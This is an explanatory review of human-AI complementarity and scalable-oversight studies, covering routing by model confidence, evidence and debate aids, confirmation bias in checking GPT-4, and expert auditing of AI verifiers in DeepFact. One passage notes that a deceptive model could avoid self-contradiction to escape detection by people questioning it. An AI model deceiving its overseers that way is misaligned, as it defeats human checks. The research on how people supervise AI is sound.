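To combine evidence-only assistance with majority votes, the team needed more ratings for each sentence. They ran the evidence condition again and opened it to the whole pool of crowdworkers, including previous participants. Each sentence now had about 6.4 ratings. On the 280 least certain sentences, individuals were right 75.1% of the time and their majority vote 84.5%.

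Using these votes in place of the unassisted ones raised the accuracy of routing from 89.3% to 91.3%. This is the paper's main result and a clear case of complementarity, because the AI alone scored 87.7% and people alone scored less. About three quarters of the remaining errors were confident mistakes by the AI, which people had no chance to correct.

The two extra points don't measure the effect of evidence, however. The 89.3% comes from the first wave, when people were new to the task, and the 91.3% comes from a later wave that admitted people who had already rated many sentences. No unassisted group worked alongside the later wave, so we can't separate the effect of the quotations from the effect of practice, which Jain and colleagues mention as a possible reason for the high figure. The later wave also had slightly more ratings per sentence, which tends to make a majority vote more accurate.

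Another problem is that the team chose the threshold of 0.62 because it gave some of the highest accuracy on these same 1,918 sentences. It therefore fits the quirks of this data, and the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on new sentences. The drop may not be large, because a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone. Jain and colleagues still call the lack of separate data for setting the threshold a key limitation.

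### Practised raters

A final wave tested practised raters with and without assistance at the same time, so it is a much better guide to how much evidence helps. The table shows individual raters' accuracy on the 280 least certain sentences.

| Wave | No help | Search results and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Second wave | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| Repeat of the evidence condition | Not tested | 75.1% |
| Final wave | 74.1% | about 76% (calculated) |

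Unassisted people improved by about seven points between the second and final waves, more than evidence had added in the second wave. People with evidence improved much less, and the difference between the two groups was no longer significant.

Routing followed the same pattern, reaching 90.3% with unassisted practised raters and 90.5% with practised raters who had evidence. Choosing the best threshold for the new ratings, 0.70, raised these figures only to 90.4% and 90.7%. People without any help from the AI therefore achieved most of the improvement over the AI alone, and at least half of the increase from 89.3% to 91.3%. There were also fewer ratings per sentence (about 3.6), which should have made a high score harder to reach.

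Jain and colleagues favour the obvious explanation, which is practice. People may have learned to find for themselves the kind of passage that the AI had been finding for them. But the crowdworkers also chose whether to return. If those who were good at the task or enjoyed it were more likely to do so, the pool could have improved even if no individual had.

The most leading kind of help, which showed people everything, including the verdicts and the confidence score, now lowered accuracy on average. People who had it were right 70.0% of the time, compared with 74.1% for people without help, a significant difference. When the team removed the confidence score but kept the verdicts and reasoning, accuracy was not significantly different from no help. In the second wave, showing everything had seemed harmless on average because gains on some sentences offset losses on others. Once people could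 do well without the AI, its correct verdicts helped them less and its mistakes hurt them more.

Even these raters were more accurate than the AI on the same sentences (70.0% against 60.5%), so routing still improved on the AI alone. Asking people about the AI's least certain verdicts helped in every wave, but giving those people evidence did not always help.

The value of evidence may therefore depend on who is checking. A company with a stable team of raters might do better to invest in training them than in an AI assistant. Someone who checks a chatbot's answer now and then is more like the second-wave raters, whom the quotations seemed to help, but probably hasn't taken a tutorial and has no majority vote to correct their mistakes.

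### Routing with newer models and other tasks

Researchers have since struggled to repeat the gain from routing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested routing on questions about facts, long texts, reasoning and deception. They used GPT-5-mini as the AI and set the thresholds on separate data. Routing was right 69.3% of the time and the AI alone 68.9%, a gain of only 0.4 percentage points.

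People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between them would have gained much more. But the AI's confidence was distributed similarly for its right and wrong answers, so it was a poor guide to which questions people should get. Routing requires people to do better than the AI on the questions they receive, but on a set of questions where the AI was least confident, unassisted people were right only 28.4% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the AI.

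Some of these questions were far harder than checking a sentence about strawberries, and many couldn't be settled with a web search. But easy factual questions were no better suited to routing. On one set of short factual questions, the AI was right 98.3% of the time, while the majority vote of people was right 81.7% of the time. Xu and colleagues left this set out of the routing test because there was almost nothing for people to correct.

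High confidence can also be badly misplaced. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tests a model that labels text for researchers, for example by how much empathy it expresses. On the empathy task, the model was at least 90% confident about 78% of the texts, but only 38.3% of those labels were right. A routing rule would have accepted all of them without human review. This isn't fact-checking, but it shows why a threshold that works on one task can't simply be reused on another.

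Jain and others have since left Google DeepMind to continue this research at a new nonprofit, which they introduced in *Sampura Research: Human-AI Complementarity for Alignment* (2026). The group's larger follow-up, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, covers 3,957 questions from eight datasets, most of them not about fact-checking. People's majority vote was right on 62.5% and the AI on 65.3%. At least one of the two was right on 78.0%, which is the most that choosing between them could have achieved. The researchers tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help. Even with the best rule for routing questions to people or the AI in each combination, the average result was 0.3 points below the better partner.

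Help from the AI again made people worse at correcting its mistakes. In one condition, people saw three possible answers from the model Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short reason for each. On the questions that Sonnet got wrong, their majority vote was correct 20.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for people without help. The researchers hid Sonnet's confidence and its ranking of the answers, so people weren't just copying its first choice.

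On FACTS, one of the factual datasets, people who saw the three answers were 26.3 points less accurate than people without help. The assistant couldn't search the web for this task, so it answered from memory. The researchers describe these comparisons as observational, so the groups may also have differed in other ways. Still, this help was almost the opposite of what had worked best with new raters in the earlier study, where people got quotations from the web and had to work out the answer themselves.

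## Helper questions and arguments for both sides

People who check a chatbot's answer usually know that the chatbot is right more often than not, and this can affect how they read the evidence. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this in *Confirmation bias*, released in 2025 and later published at the AAAI conference. They told participants that a model was usually but not always correct, then tried two ways of helping them judge its answers. In one study, people read arguments for both possible answers. In the other, they searched the web with the help of questions the model had written.

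Both studies are part of research on scalable oversight, which examines how people can supervise models more knowledgeable than themselves. The researchers therefore wanted questions that few participants could answer from memory, so they asked about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model answered exactly 75% of the questions correctly.

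### Arguments for both answers

In the first study, 192 crowdworkers answered four questions each, three that the model got right and one that it got wrong. They gave their best guess, chatted with a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and then answered again. They couldn't look anything up elsewhere, but they had tips for spotting the model's mistakes, such as resetting the conversation and asking again to see whether its response changed. Before the chat, half of them also read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer.

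| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First guess, without help | 55% |
| After chatting with the model | 69% |
| After reading both arguments and chatting | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Chatting helped people a lot, but on average they would have done better by copying the model. The arguments didn't significantly improve overall accuracy.

When the model was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate than people who hadn't. The contrastive explanations in Si and colleagues' study had a similar benefit, but they made people less accurate when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such loss. They hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests.

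The lack of an overall gain isn't strong evidence either. Because the model was wrong on only one question in four, a 16-point improvement on those questions would raise overall accuracy by four points, the same as the gap between 69% and 73%. The researchers chose the number of participants to compare people with the model, not to detect a small difference between the two groups.

Each participant saw one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of the 192 still answered it correctly. The conversations show that in 20 of these cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the chat. In another 12, the participant had apparently picked the opposite of what they meant, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. The other 40 people caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies, so questioning the model exposed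 about one error in five.

These people often relied on contradictions, as did those who rejected wrong explanations in the study by Si and colleagues, but a deceptive model could deliberately avoid contradictions. The researchers also had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's questioning on new questions. Imitating one person's long exchanges raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%, probably because the model had more steps to reconsider its answers, not because the person had a better way of judging its claims.

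### Questions to guide research

The second study came closer to ordinary fact-checking. The 106 participants were freelancers in the UK who had completed a short trial version. Each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For every question, they read a long answer from a June 2023 version of GPT-4, then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without using other AI systems. Half of them also saw six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer, each with a note on its importance.

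One task was to choose the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." GPT-4 chose the sentence with *klaku*, which it translated as "cry", over the one with *krixa*, which it translated as "scream". Its high-priority helper questions were about the exact meaning of each word, and a low-priority one was about whether any idioms might affect the translation.

People with helper questions were right 73% of the time and people without them 74%, so neither group beat the 75% they could have scored by copying GPT-4. A separate group of ten people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were also right 73% of the time. The two best scores in the study, about 90% and 88%, came from this group, but so did two of the worst, 50% and 58%. With only ten people, this range mostly shows how much individual researchers vary.

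Among the first 67 participants, those with helper questions did slightly but significantly worse than those without (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer and were told more clearly that they could research for longer. Across all participants, the helper questions made people less willing to move towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but no less willing when it was wrong.

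Part of the problem was the quality of the questions. Experts reviewed the questions accompanying GPT-4's 12 wrong answers and judged that only 39% would probably lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the average was 55%. For Lojban, just four of 18 seemed useful. This isn't very surprising, because GPT-4 was supposed to point people towards its own mistakes.

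Automating the research didn't help either. Recchia and colleagues adapted the SAFE rater to this kind of question and trained GPT-4o on the recorded searches of the two best researchers. Neither approach beat asking the model directly for an answer.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Participants recorded how likely they thought each answer was to be correct at three points: before seeing GPT-4's answer, after reading it, and after their research. On average, research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong and their confidence should have fallen. The increase was larger when GPT-4 was right, so confidence tracked correctness to some extent.

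The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. In their written summaries, participants often treated finding no evidence against the model's answer as support for it. The published version of *Confirmation bias* quotes one participant who found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct, although its answer was wrong.

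It can be reasonable to trust an answer more when a search finds nothing that contradicts it. Suppose a model gives 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones, and searches contradict ten of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Of the 90 uncontradicted answers, 75 are right, so a careful reader should raise their confidence in those from 75% to 83%. But they should also reject the ten contradicted answers, which would lower their average confidence in the wrong answers from 75% to 50%. The participants' average confidence in the wrong answers rose instead, so they probably missed contradictions or gave too much weight to evidence that agreed with the model.

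Another possible reason is that web pages about the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong would mislead almost anyone. Everyone in the main experiment saw the same answer to a given question, so the study can't rule this out. A better test would show some people the opposite answer before they did the same research. The ten people who never saw the answer were no more accurate, which is slight evidence against a large effect of seeing it first, though that group was very small. The researchers caution that the bias may be weaker with expert judges or better forms of help.

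### Answering if you know and deferring if you don't

An earlier experiment was more encouraging. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had people answer questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. They did substantially better than the chatbot alone, and better than they did without it. The questions came from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which asks about long stories. People had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the whole story.

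Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts to find out why this had worked. On MMLU, people were less accurate after longer conversations, though one might expect the opposite if cross-examining the chatbot had helped them. Those who answered correctly took an average of 4.5 turns, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when people asked the chatbot nothing. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the model said.

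An invented example shows why this works. Suppose a person has to answer 100 questions with two possible answers each. They know the answers to 30 and guess the other 70, so alone they get 30 + 35 = 65 right. The model gets 70 right, made up of 21 of the 30 that the person knows and 49 of the others. If the person answers the 30 they know and accepts the model's answers to the rest, together they get 30 + 49 = 79 right.

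| | Person alone | Model alone | Together | Model errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 65 | 70 | 79 | 9 of 30 |
| Better model | 65 | 95 | 95 | 0 of 5 |

With the weaker model, this counts as complementarity, even though the person hasn't evaluated any of the model's reasoning. They corrected nine errors because they already knew those answers, and accepted all 21 errors on questions where they needed a way to tell whether the model was right.

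The second row assumes that the better model also knows the 30 answers that the person knows, so the person has nothing to add. All five of its remaining errors are on questions where the person defers to it. If the person were mistaken about even two of the 30, the combined score would fall to 93, below that of the model alone. In general, the gain over the model is

*k × (h − a)*

where *k* is the share of questions that people think they know, *h* is how often they are right on those questions and *a* is how often the model is. This is the same condition as for confidence-based routing, except that it depends on the person's confidence instead of the model's. As models learn more, *a* approaches *h* and the gain disappears. On the easy factual questions that Xu and colleagues left out of their routing test, the AI was already well ahead of people.

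The transcripts don't prove that people used this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the pattern could have appeared even if cross-examination helped. Deferral also can't explain the gains on QuALITY, because people didn't know the stories beforehand. Conversation length had no clear relationship with accuracy there. The reanalysis weakens the case that Bowman and colleagues had found a way to supervise stronger models, but it leaves part of their result unexplained.

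### Debates about COVID-19 claims

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) report a more positive result in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which tested debate on subjects where people already hold strong opinions. They recruited 68 people in the United States, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. These judges assessed a pool of 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

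Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false. Two copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then argued for opposite answers over three rounds. Both had relevant sources to cite, and the judge could question either copy before giving a final answer. For comparison, judges also assessed claims with a single GPT-4o adviser that argued for an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. Each session took about 11 minutes.

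Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The final ten-point difference was significant. The difference was largest for judges with mainstream views, at 15 points. Only about half of that came from improvement with debate, and most of the rest came from the single adviser, which lowered their accuracy from 63% to 56%. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage was about five points and not significant.

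Debate was better at protecting correct beliefs than at changing wrong ones. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of sessions with a single adviser. But among all judges who started wrong and at least 70% confident, only a third changed to the right answer after a debate. Single advisers corrected slightly more of these judges, though the difference could easily be noise.

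(The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* at the NeurIPS 2025 conference also covers claims about climate change. The figures here are from the first version, in which people judged only COVID-19 claims and AI judges handled the climate claims.)

### Unreliable advisers and mostly reliable ones

These studies differ most obviously in what they compared their help with. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with an adviser that was no more reliable than a coin flip. *Confirmation bias* used a model that gave its own answer and was right 75% of the time, which is much harder to beat and closer to how people use chatbots.

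The COVID-19 results allow a rough estimate of how much this matters, because they also show how judges did when the single adviser argued for the right answer and when it argued for the wrong one.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the right answer (calculated) | 62% | 84% |
| Single adviser, arguing for the wrong answer (calculated) | 61% | 37% |

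If the adviser had been right 75% of the time and judges had responded the same way, the judges would have been right about 72% of the time, slightly more often than after a debate. Debate and a single adviser would do equally well if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. Judges who knew the adviser was fairly reliable might have responded differently, probably by accepting more of its answers, both right and wrong. Still, the two studies may disagree less than their main results suggest.

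The debates were also better than the arguments GPT-3.5 wrote. The debaters had sources and could answer each other, whereas GPT-3.5 wrote one argument for each side from memory. Google DeepMind's one-turn debate had web evidence but no rebuttals, and it didn't help people either, so being able to reply may matter. The subjects differed too, and someone who has lived through a pandemic can probably follow an argument about masks more easily than one about Lojban grammar. Judges in the debates also had less reason to defer, because no single model had told them which answer it preferred. No experiment here varied these features one at a time.

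GPT-4o scored 69.8% when judging the debates itself, almost the same as people, so it is also unclear how much the human judges added. When the researchers gave it profiles matching the human judges' backgrounds and beliefs, and let the debaters see those profiles, it scored 78.5%. A fairer test of whether debate helps people would compare debate with a strong model that argues for the answer it believes. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public study in which human judges did better with any oversight method than with a frontier model used this way.

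## Experts auditing an AI verifier on research reports

Most people in the experiments so far knew little about the subjects they were judging. For *DeepFact*, released in March 2026, researchers at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University recruited specialists and gave them deep research reports on questions from their own fields. Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of a set of hidden test claims right. After three rounds of reviewing verdicts from AI systems, they got 90.9% right, but the study's design makes it hard to say how much of the gain came from the AI.

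### Citations that don't settle a claim

Deep research reports look easier to check than ordinary chatbot answers because they come with links. The easiest check is to open each link and see whether the page supports the sentence. Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep FinResearch Bench* with four commercial research agents' reports on large US companies. One report gave February 2024 as the date the UK's competition regulator closed its investigation into Amazon's marketplace, but the government page it cited lists 3 November. A reader who didn't open the link would have had little reason to doubt the date.

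The same check also fails some true claims. One report correctly valued Synopsys's purchase of Ansys at about $35 billion, but it linked to a press release that had apparently never existed. Another gave the right number of Amazon shares but cited a page that doesn't mention it. Haque and colleagues found that cited sources supported 86.0% of the claims in OpenAI's reports but only 53.2% of those in Grok's. These figures measure citation support, so a reader can't use them to work out how many of the claims are false.

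A claim can also be wrong even when the cited page supports it. One report in *DeepFact* mentioned research on training special models to score long texts, and cited a paper that describes an earlier study that way. A human checker read the earlier study and found that its researchers had used existing language models as judges and had not trained any special models.

Other sentences have no link. Han and colleagues trace these to an earlier citation, but that doesn't always help, because a sentence may combine findings from several papers, so that no single page contains the whole claim.

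*DeepFact* therefore checked whether the wider scientific literature supports each sentence. It labeled each one "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory", and one bad detail was enough to fail a whole sentence. In a pilot, a report could contain hundreds of claims, and a single hard one could take hours to check. Small gaps in expertise also made checking slower and less reliable, for example when someone who specialized in training language models by reinforcement learning checked a report about language models that retrieve documents. Adding a second checker often didn't help, because a checker from a slightly different specialty tended to defer to the first.

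### The specialists and the planted errors

The experts were PhD students in control theory, environmental engineering, education, public health and engineering management. They had published as first authors and reviewed papers in their areas. Each wrote six research questions on narrow topics they knew well. Research systems from OpenAI (using o3), Google (using Gemini 2.5 Pro) and an open-source project (using a Qwen model) then each wrote two reports per expert. From each system's two reports, the expert chose the one they felt most confident about checking.

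These conditions are favourable for human checkers, but the group was very small. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five experts at three reports each.

The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report. They favoured claims that were central to the report's argument and claims that an AI checker had flagged as probably wrong, so the sample was harder than the average sentence. Among these they hid 143 claims with known answers. Of these, 23 were true claims with a narrow scope and a citation, which both a model and a person had checked. The other 120 were real sentences into which the researchers had put an error, modelled on mistakes they had seen in the pilot:

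- One sentence swapped two papers on antibiotic resistance, crediting each with the other's finding.
- In another, "about one" resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells became one in every 300.
- A third concerned 245 people learning languages on Duolingo. In the original, perseverance was among several factors linked to better listening scores, and in the altered version it was the "primary factor".

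The experts knew that the batches contained hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. They also reported high confidence in their labels. Even so, they got only 87 of the 143 right.

### Auditing disputed claims

Researchers usually have experts label a test set once and then count a model as wrong whenever it disagrees. The *DeepFact* team allowed the model to challenge the label first, in a procedure they call audit-then-score:

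1. Experts label the claims alone, which sets the starting labels.
2. An AI verifier labels the same claims and gives its evidence and reasons.
3. Where the verifier disagrees with the current label, an expert compares the two cases and either keeps the label or changes it.
4. The researchers score the verifier against the revised labels, which also become the starting point for the next round.

The first verifier was SmolAgents, a general-purpose research agent running on GPT-4.1. The next two were versions of the team's own verifier, DeepFact-Eval, running first on GPT-4.1 and then on GPT-5. All of these models date from 2025. The experts didn't know how good each verifier was, and the instructions warned them that both the AI's labels and their own contained mistakes.

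| Stage | Hidden claims labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| Experts alone | 60.8% |
| After auditing SmolAgents | 80.4% |
| After auditing DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | about 86% |
| After auditing DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

Even the last step, a gain of 4.9 points, was statistically significant when the researchers allowed for differences between reports. They also calculated that final accuracy would have been 89.5% if experts had reviewed a random three quarters of the disputes in each round, and 76.2% if they had reviewed a quarter.

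### Experts' responses to right and wrong verdicts

The researchers also traced how each hidden claim changed. Their percentages add up to the results of the first audit, and the claim counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Expert at first | Verifier | Expert after audit | Share | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 22.4% | 32 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5.6% | 8 |
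| Right | Wrong | Right | 13.3% | 19 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 2.8% | 4 |
| Right | Right | Right | 44.8% | 64 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 11.2% | 16 |

The verifier alone was right on 104 of the 143 claims, or 72.7%. The experts scored 60.8% before the audit and 80.4% after it, so on these claims the experts and the verifier together were more accurate than either alone.

The experts accepted 32 of the verifier's 40 correct challenges to their labels and rejected 19 of its 23 wrong ones. The crowdworkers studied by Si and colleagues did far worse when explanations were wrong, but they had to judge unfamiliar claims with the explanation in front of them. The experts had already researched each claim and committed to a label, which probably made them harder to sway.

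The amount of over-reliance depends on how it is defined. The verifier led experts to abandon a correct label only four times. Counting every wrong answer on a claim that the verifier also got wrong gives 20 out of 39, but the experts had made 16 of those 20 mistakes on their own.

Those 16 claims show a weakness in the procedure. It audits only disagreements, so an error that both the expert and the verifier miss stays in the labels. Such errors made up more than half of the 28 that remained after the first audit. A later verifier can trigger an audit of these claims if it reaches a different verdict, which may partly explain why accuracy kept rising.

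### Most hidden claims were false

Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so labelling every one "unsupported" would have scored 84%. The unaided experts scored 23 points below that baseline. They were still below it after the first audit but finished seven points above it.

The experts didn't know the proportion, so they couldn't have used this strategy deliberately. But because of the imbalance, an expert who merely became more suspicious would have improved, even without getting better at weighing evidence. In each of the 63 disputes in the first audit, one side thought the claim was supported and the other thought it wasn't. If disputed claims were false as often as hidden claims in general, an expert who always judged the claim unsupported would have been right about 84% of the time. The experts were right in 51 of the 63, or 81%.

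The totals imply that the experts got better at spotting planted errors. Before the audits, they caught at most 87 of the 120 errors (73%). Afterwards they had only 13 wrong answers left, so they must have caught at least 107 (89%). Their performance on the 23 true claims is much less certain. Given the final score, they could have labelled anywhere from 10 to 23 of these correctly, so they may also have started rejecting more true claims.

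Because of the imbalance, the 60.8% may also understate how accurate experts are on ordinary claims. Suppose an expert catches 55% of errors and accepts 90% of true claims. That expert would score about 61% on the hidden claims. Only 27% of the ordinary claims in the test set were unsupported, so the same expert would score about 81% on those, assuming natural errors are as hard to catch as planted ones. The researchers concluded that experts are unreliable labellers for this kind of text. Missing nearly half of the errors would justify some of that concern, but it doesn't follow from the 60.8% that four in ten of an expert's ordinary labels are wrong.

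### No second look without the AI

The experts returned to the same claims over several audits, re-examining 361 of the 621 test claims in the first, 247 in the second and 182 in the third. They came to know the reports and the literature better as they went, and some of the improvement may have come from looking again. In Google DeepMind's experiments, the pool of unassisted raters scored about seven points higher in a later wave.

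The study can't separate this effect from the AI's because it had no group that re-examined claims without seeing the AI's output. A quality check about a month later doesn't separate them either, because the experts could see all the verifiers' verdicts and reasons when they labelled the ordinary claims again. They matched their earlier decisions 92.7% of the time. For the hidden claims, the researchers revealed how they had made them, and the experts agreed with the intended answer in 99.3% of cases, which is good evidence that the planted errors really were errors.

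The experts corrected none of the 16 claims that they and the first verifier had both got wrong. But the procedure sent experts back only to disputed claims, so they probably never took a second look at those 16. If so, the lack of corrections doesn't show that a second look would have failed to fix them.

Knowing that a claim is disputed is also useful by itself. In the first audit, the experts had been wrong on 40 of the 63 disputed claims (63%) and 16 of the 80 undisputed ones (20%), so a list of sentences to recheck, without verdicts or reasons, would have pointed them to most of their mistakes. A better experiment would give one group only that list, another the list and the verifier's sources, and a third everything. That would show whether experts need the AI's argument or mainly need to know which sentences to recheck. The sources would probably help a good deal, because finding the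 right paper takes a long time.

It also isn't clear how much the human auditors added. When the researchers had the AI verifiers audit one another instead, every pairing was more accurate than the audited verifier alone, and it made little difference whether the stronger verifier audited the weaker or the reverse. Some of the gain from expert auditing may therefore come from comparing two separate investigations of a claim, whether a person or an AI compares them. The team plans to use mainly AI auditors for future updates and to bring experts back once more than 5% of the verdicts have changed.

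### How DeepFact-Eval checks a claim

SAFE splits a sentence into small facts and judges each one from search snippets. DeepFact-Eval keeps the sentence whole and works from full documents:

1. It reads the entire report to establish what the sentence means in context.
2. It writes up to five search queries, chosen to cover different parts of the relevant literature.
3. It retrieves the documents and summarizes them.
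4. It puts follow-up questions to each document, looking for details that the summary left out.
5. It decides whether it has enough evidence. If not, it can search once more before it gives a verdict with reasons.

The fourth step matters because many errors in research reports are small. A summary might confirm that a study linked perseverance to listening scores without mentioning that motivation and age also played a part.

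The researchers compared several verifiers on the 621 test claims, counting both "inconclusive" and "contradictory" as "unsupported". FIRE is a fact-checker that decides after each search whether it is confident enough to stop. GPT-Researcher is an open-source research agent that the team adapted to check claims. All the systems ran on GPT-4.1. The last column is a rough calculation from the other figures and the share of supported claims.

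| Verifier | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | 40.6% | about 80% |
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 37.0% | about 77% |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 58.3% | about 60% |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 98.9% | about 25% |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 88.2% | about 77% |

SAFE rejected about as many unsupported claims as DeepFact-Eval did. It scored low because it also rejected nearly six in ten supported claims. Evidence for a research claim is often spread across a paper, so a snippet rarely contains all of it, and SAFE counts missing evidence against the claim. Because about 60% of the claims were supported, a system that accepted every claim would have beaten SAFE, VeriScore and FIRE.

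The scoring rule made this worse, because SAFE labels separate facts and the researchers failed a sentence if SAFE failed any one of them. If SAFE had an independent 80% chance of passing each true fact, it would pass a true sentence containing four facts only 41% of the time. The comparison does show that SAFE judges whole sentences in research reports poorly, but SAFE wasn't built for that task.

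GPT-Researcher, by contrast, accepted almost every claim, apparently because it treated documents on the same topic as support for the specific claim. Its accuracy slipped to 68.3% when it was allowed to search more deeply. This is the more dangerous pattern for a reader, since the verifier would approve three quarters of the unsupported claims.

DeepFact-Eval still makes both kinds of mistake. It accepted the claim about special models for scoring long texts because it found the paper that describes the earlier study and didn't check the study itself. It also accepted a sentence that listed Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions, among datasets that require several steps of reasoning. It confirmed that researchers used the dataset but missed the error in how the sentence described it.

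Accuracy also depended on the underlying model, rising to 87.2% with GPT-5 and falling to 72.5% with Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model. A cheaper version that checks ten related claims together scored 76.3% with GPT-4.1.

### Labels that the verifier helped to write

The 83.4% is also a problem because DeepFact-Eval influenced the labels it was scored against. In the second and third audits, experts revised labels after reading its verdicts and reasons. If these led an expert to accept a mistake, the mistake became the official label, and the verifier was scored as correct for matching it. The GPT-5 version scored highest and was also the last one used to propose changes.

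Under audit-then-score, a new verifier should be able to dispute labels before anyone scores it. The researchers didn't give the comparison systems this chance, on the grounds that none did better than DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims. If SAFE was right about an ordinary claim and the current label was wrong, SAFE was still marked wrong.

These advantages probably don't explain the whole lead. The researchers set the answers to the hidden claims when they built them, so no verifier could influence those answers, and no verifier scored higher than DeepFact-Eval on these claims. SmolAgents had also proposed changes to the labels, in the first audit, but scored only 68.8%, although later rounds may have undone some of its changes. DeepFact-Eval led GPT-Researcher by around 14 points, with a margin of error of roughly eight points. That margin reflects the small number of reports and doesn't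 account for any bias in the labels.

Datasets labelled by other teams provide a more independent test, but their results are harder to interpret. On 188 scientific claims from the SciFact dataset, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the existing labels 84.6% of the time. After examining the 29 disagreements, the researchers raised their estimate of its accuracy to 94.7%. In 12 cases, they found that the dataset's own evidence didn't justify its label, and they counted all 12 in the verifier's favour, though a poorly justified label can still be right. For the other 17, experts compared the dataset's explanation with the verifier's without knowing which was which. They could settle only ten, preferring the dataset's explanation in six and the verifier's in four.

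On ExpertQA, a set of chatbot answers to questions that experts had written, the verifier agreed with just 55% of 200 labels. Half of the sampled labels were "definitely correct" and half "definitely incorrect", so random guessing would have agreed with about 50%. Some of the disagreements involved sentences that nobody can verify, such as a suggestion that the user narrow the question. To explain the rest, the researchers rely on the blind review in which experts sided with the verifier on 28 of 30 disputed claims. If that rate holds for all such disputes, more than a third of the labels that ExpertQA's annotators were most certain about were wrong. That is possible, but the reviewers were allowed to use language models for their research, so they may have repeated some of the verifier's mistakes.

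## AI fact-checks shown to news readers

The specialists who audited research reports knew their subjects and had researched every claim. Most people who ask a model whether something is true have neither advantage. Four studies tested AI help for ordinary readers, but all of them had people judge news claims, usually a headline or a sentence. The same help might work differently for long AI answers.

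### ChatGPT's checks of political headlines

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, ran a preregistered trial with 2,159 people who matched the US population in age, gender, race, education and party. Everyone saw the same 40 real political headlines, half of them true. About half the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the rest said whether they would share it. Within each half there were four groups:

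- One saw only the headlines.
- One saw ChatGPT's fact-check under every headline.
- One could click a button to reveal ChatGPT's fact-check.
- One saw fact-checks written by a person.

At the time, ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5 without web search. The researchers gave it each headline, asked whether it was likely to be true, and sorted its replies.

| | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
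| 20 true headlines | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The main measure was discernment, the share of true headlines people believed minus the share of false ones they believed. Someone who believes 60% of the true headlines and 40% of the false ones has a discernment of 20 points. Because half the headlines were true, a two-point change in discernment is a one-point change in accuracy.

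ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 points when they appeared under every headline, a drop that could easily be due to chance. They made almost no difference when people had to click to see them. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points. ChatGPT's fact-checks also had no significant effect on sharing discernment, which the human ones raised by nine points.

This comparison between human and AI authors isn't fair, because the human fact-checks opened by stating whether the claim was true or false, and the researchers wrote them knowing the answers. They also added the human fact-check group a year later, at the request of the paper's reviewers. The 18 points therefore show what a clear and correct fact-check can do, whoever writes it.

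### Wrong and unsure fact-checks

When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in that headline fell by 12.8 points. When it was unsure about a false headline, belief rose by 9.1 points. Only six of the 40 headlines fell into these two categories, but by calculation they account for about 3.5 points of the 4.5-point drop in discernment.

The second result is surprising because admitting uncertainty seems responsible. ChatGPT's uncertain replies often contained phrases such as "It is possible that", which readers may have taken as mild support for the headline. But the result rests on only two headlines, and something particular to them could explain it.

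It is also surprising that ChatGPT's 18 correct warnings about false headlines didn't significantly reduce belief in them, but the human fact-checks hardly reduced it either. Nearly all the benefit of the human fact-checks came from raising belief in true headlines by 15.6 points, and ChatGPT recognized only three of the true headlines as true.

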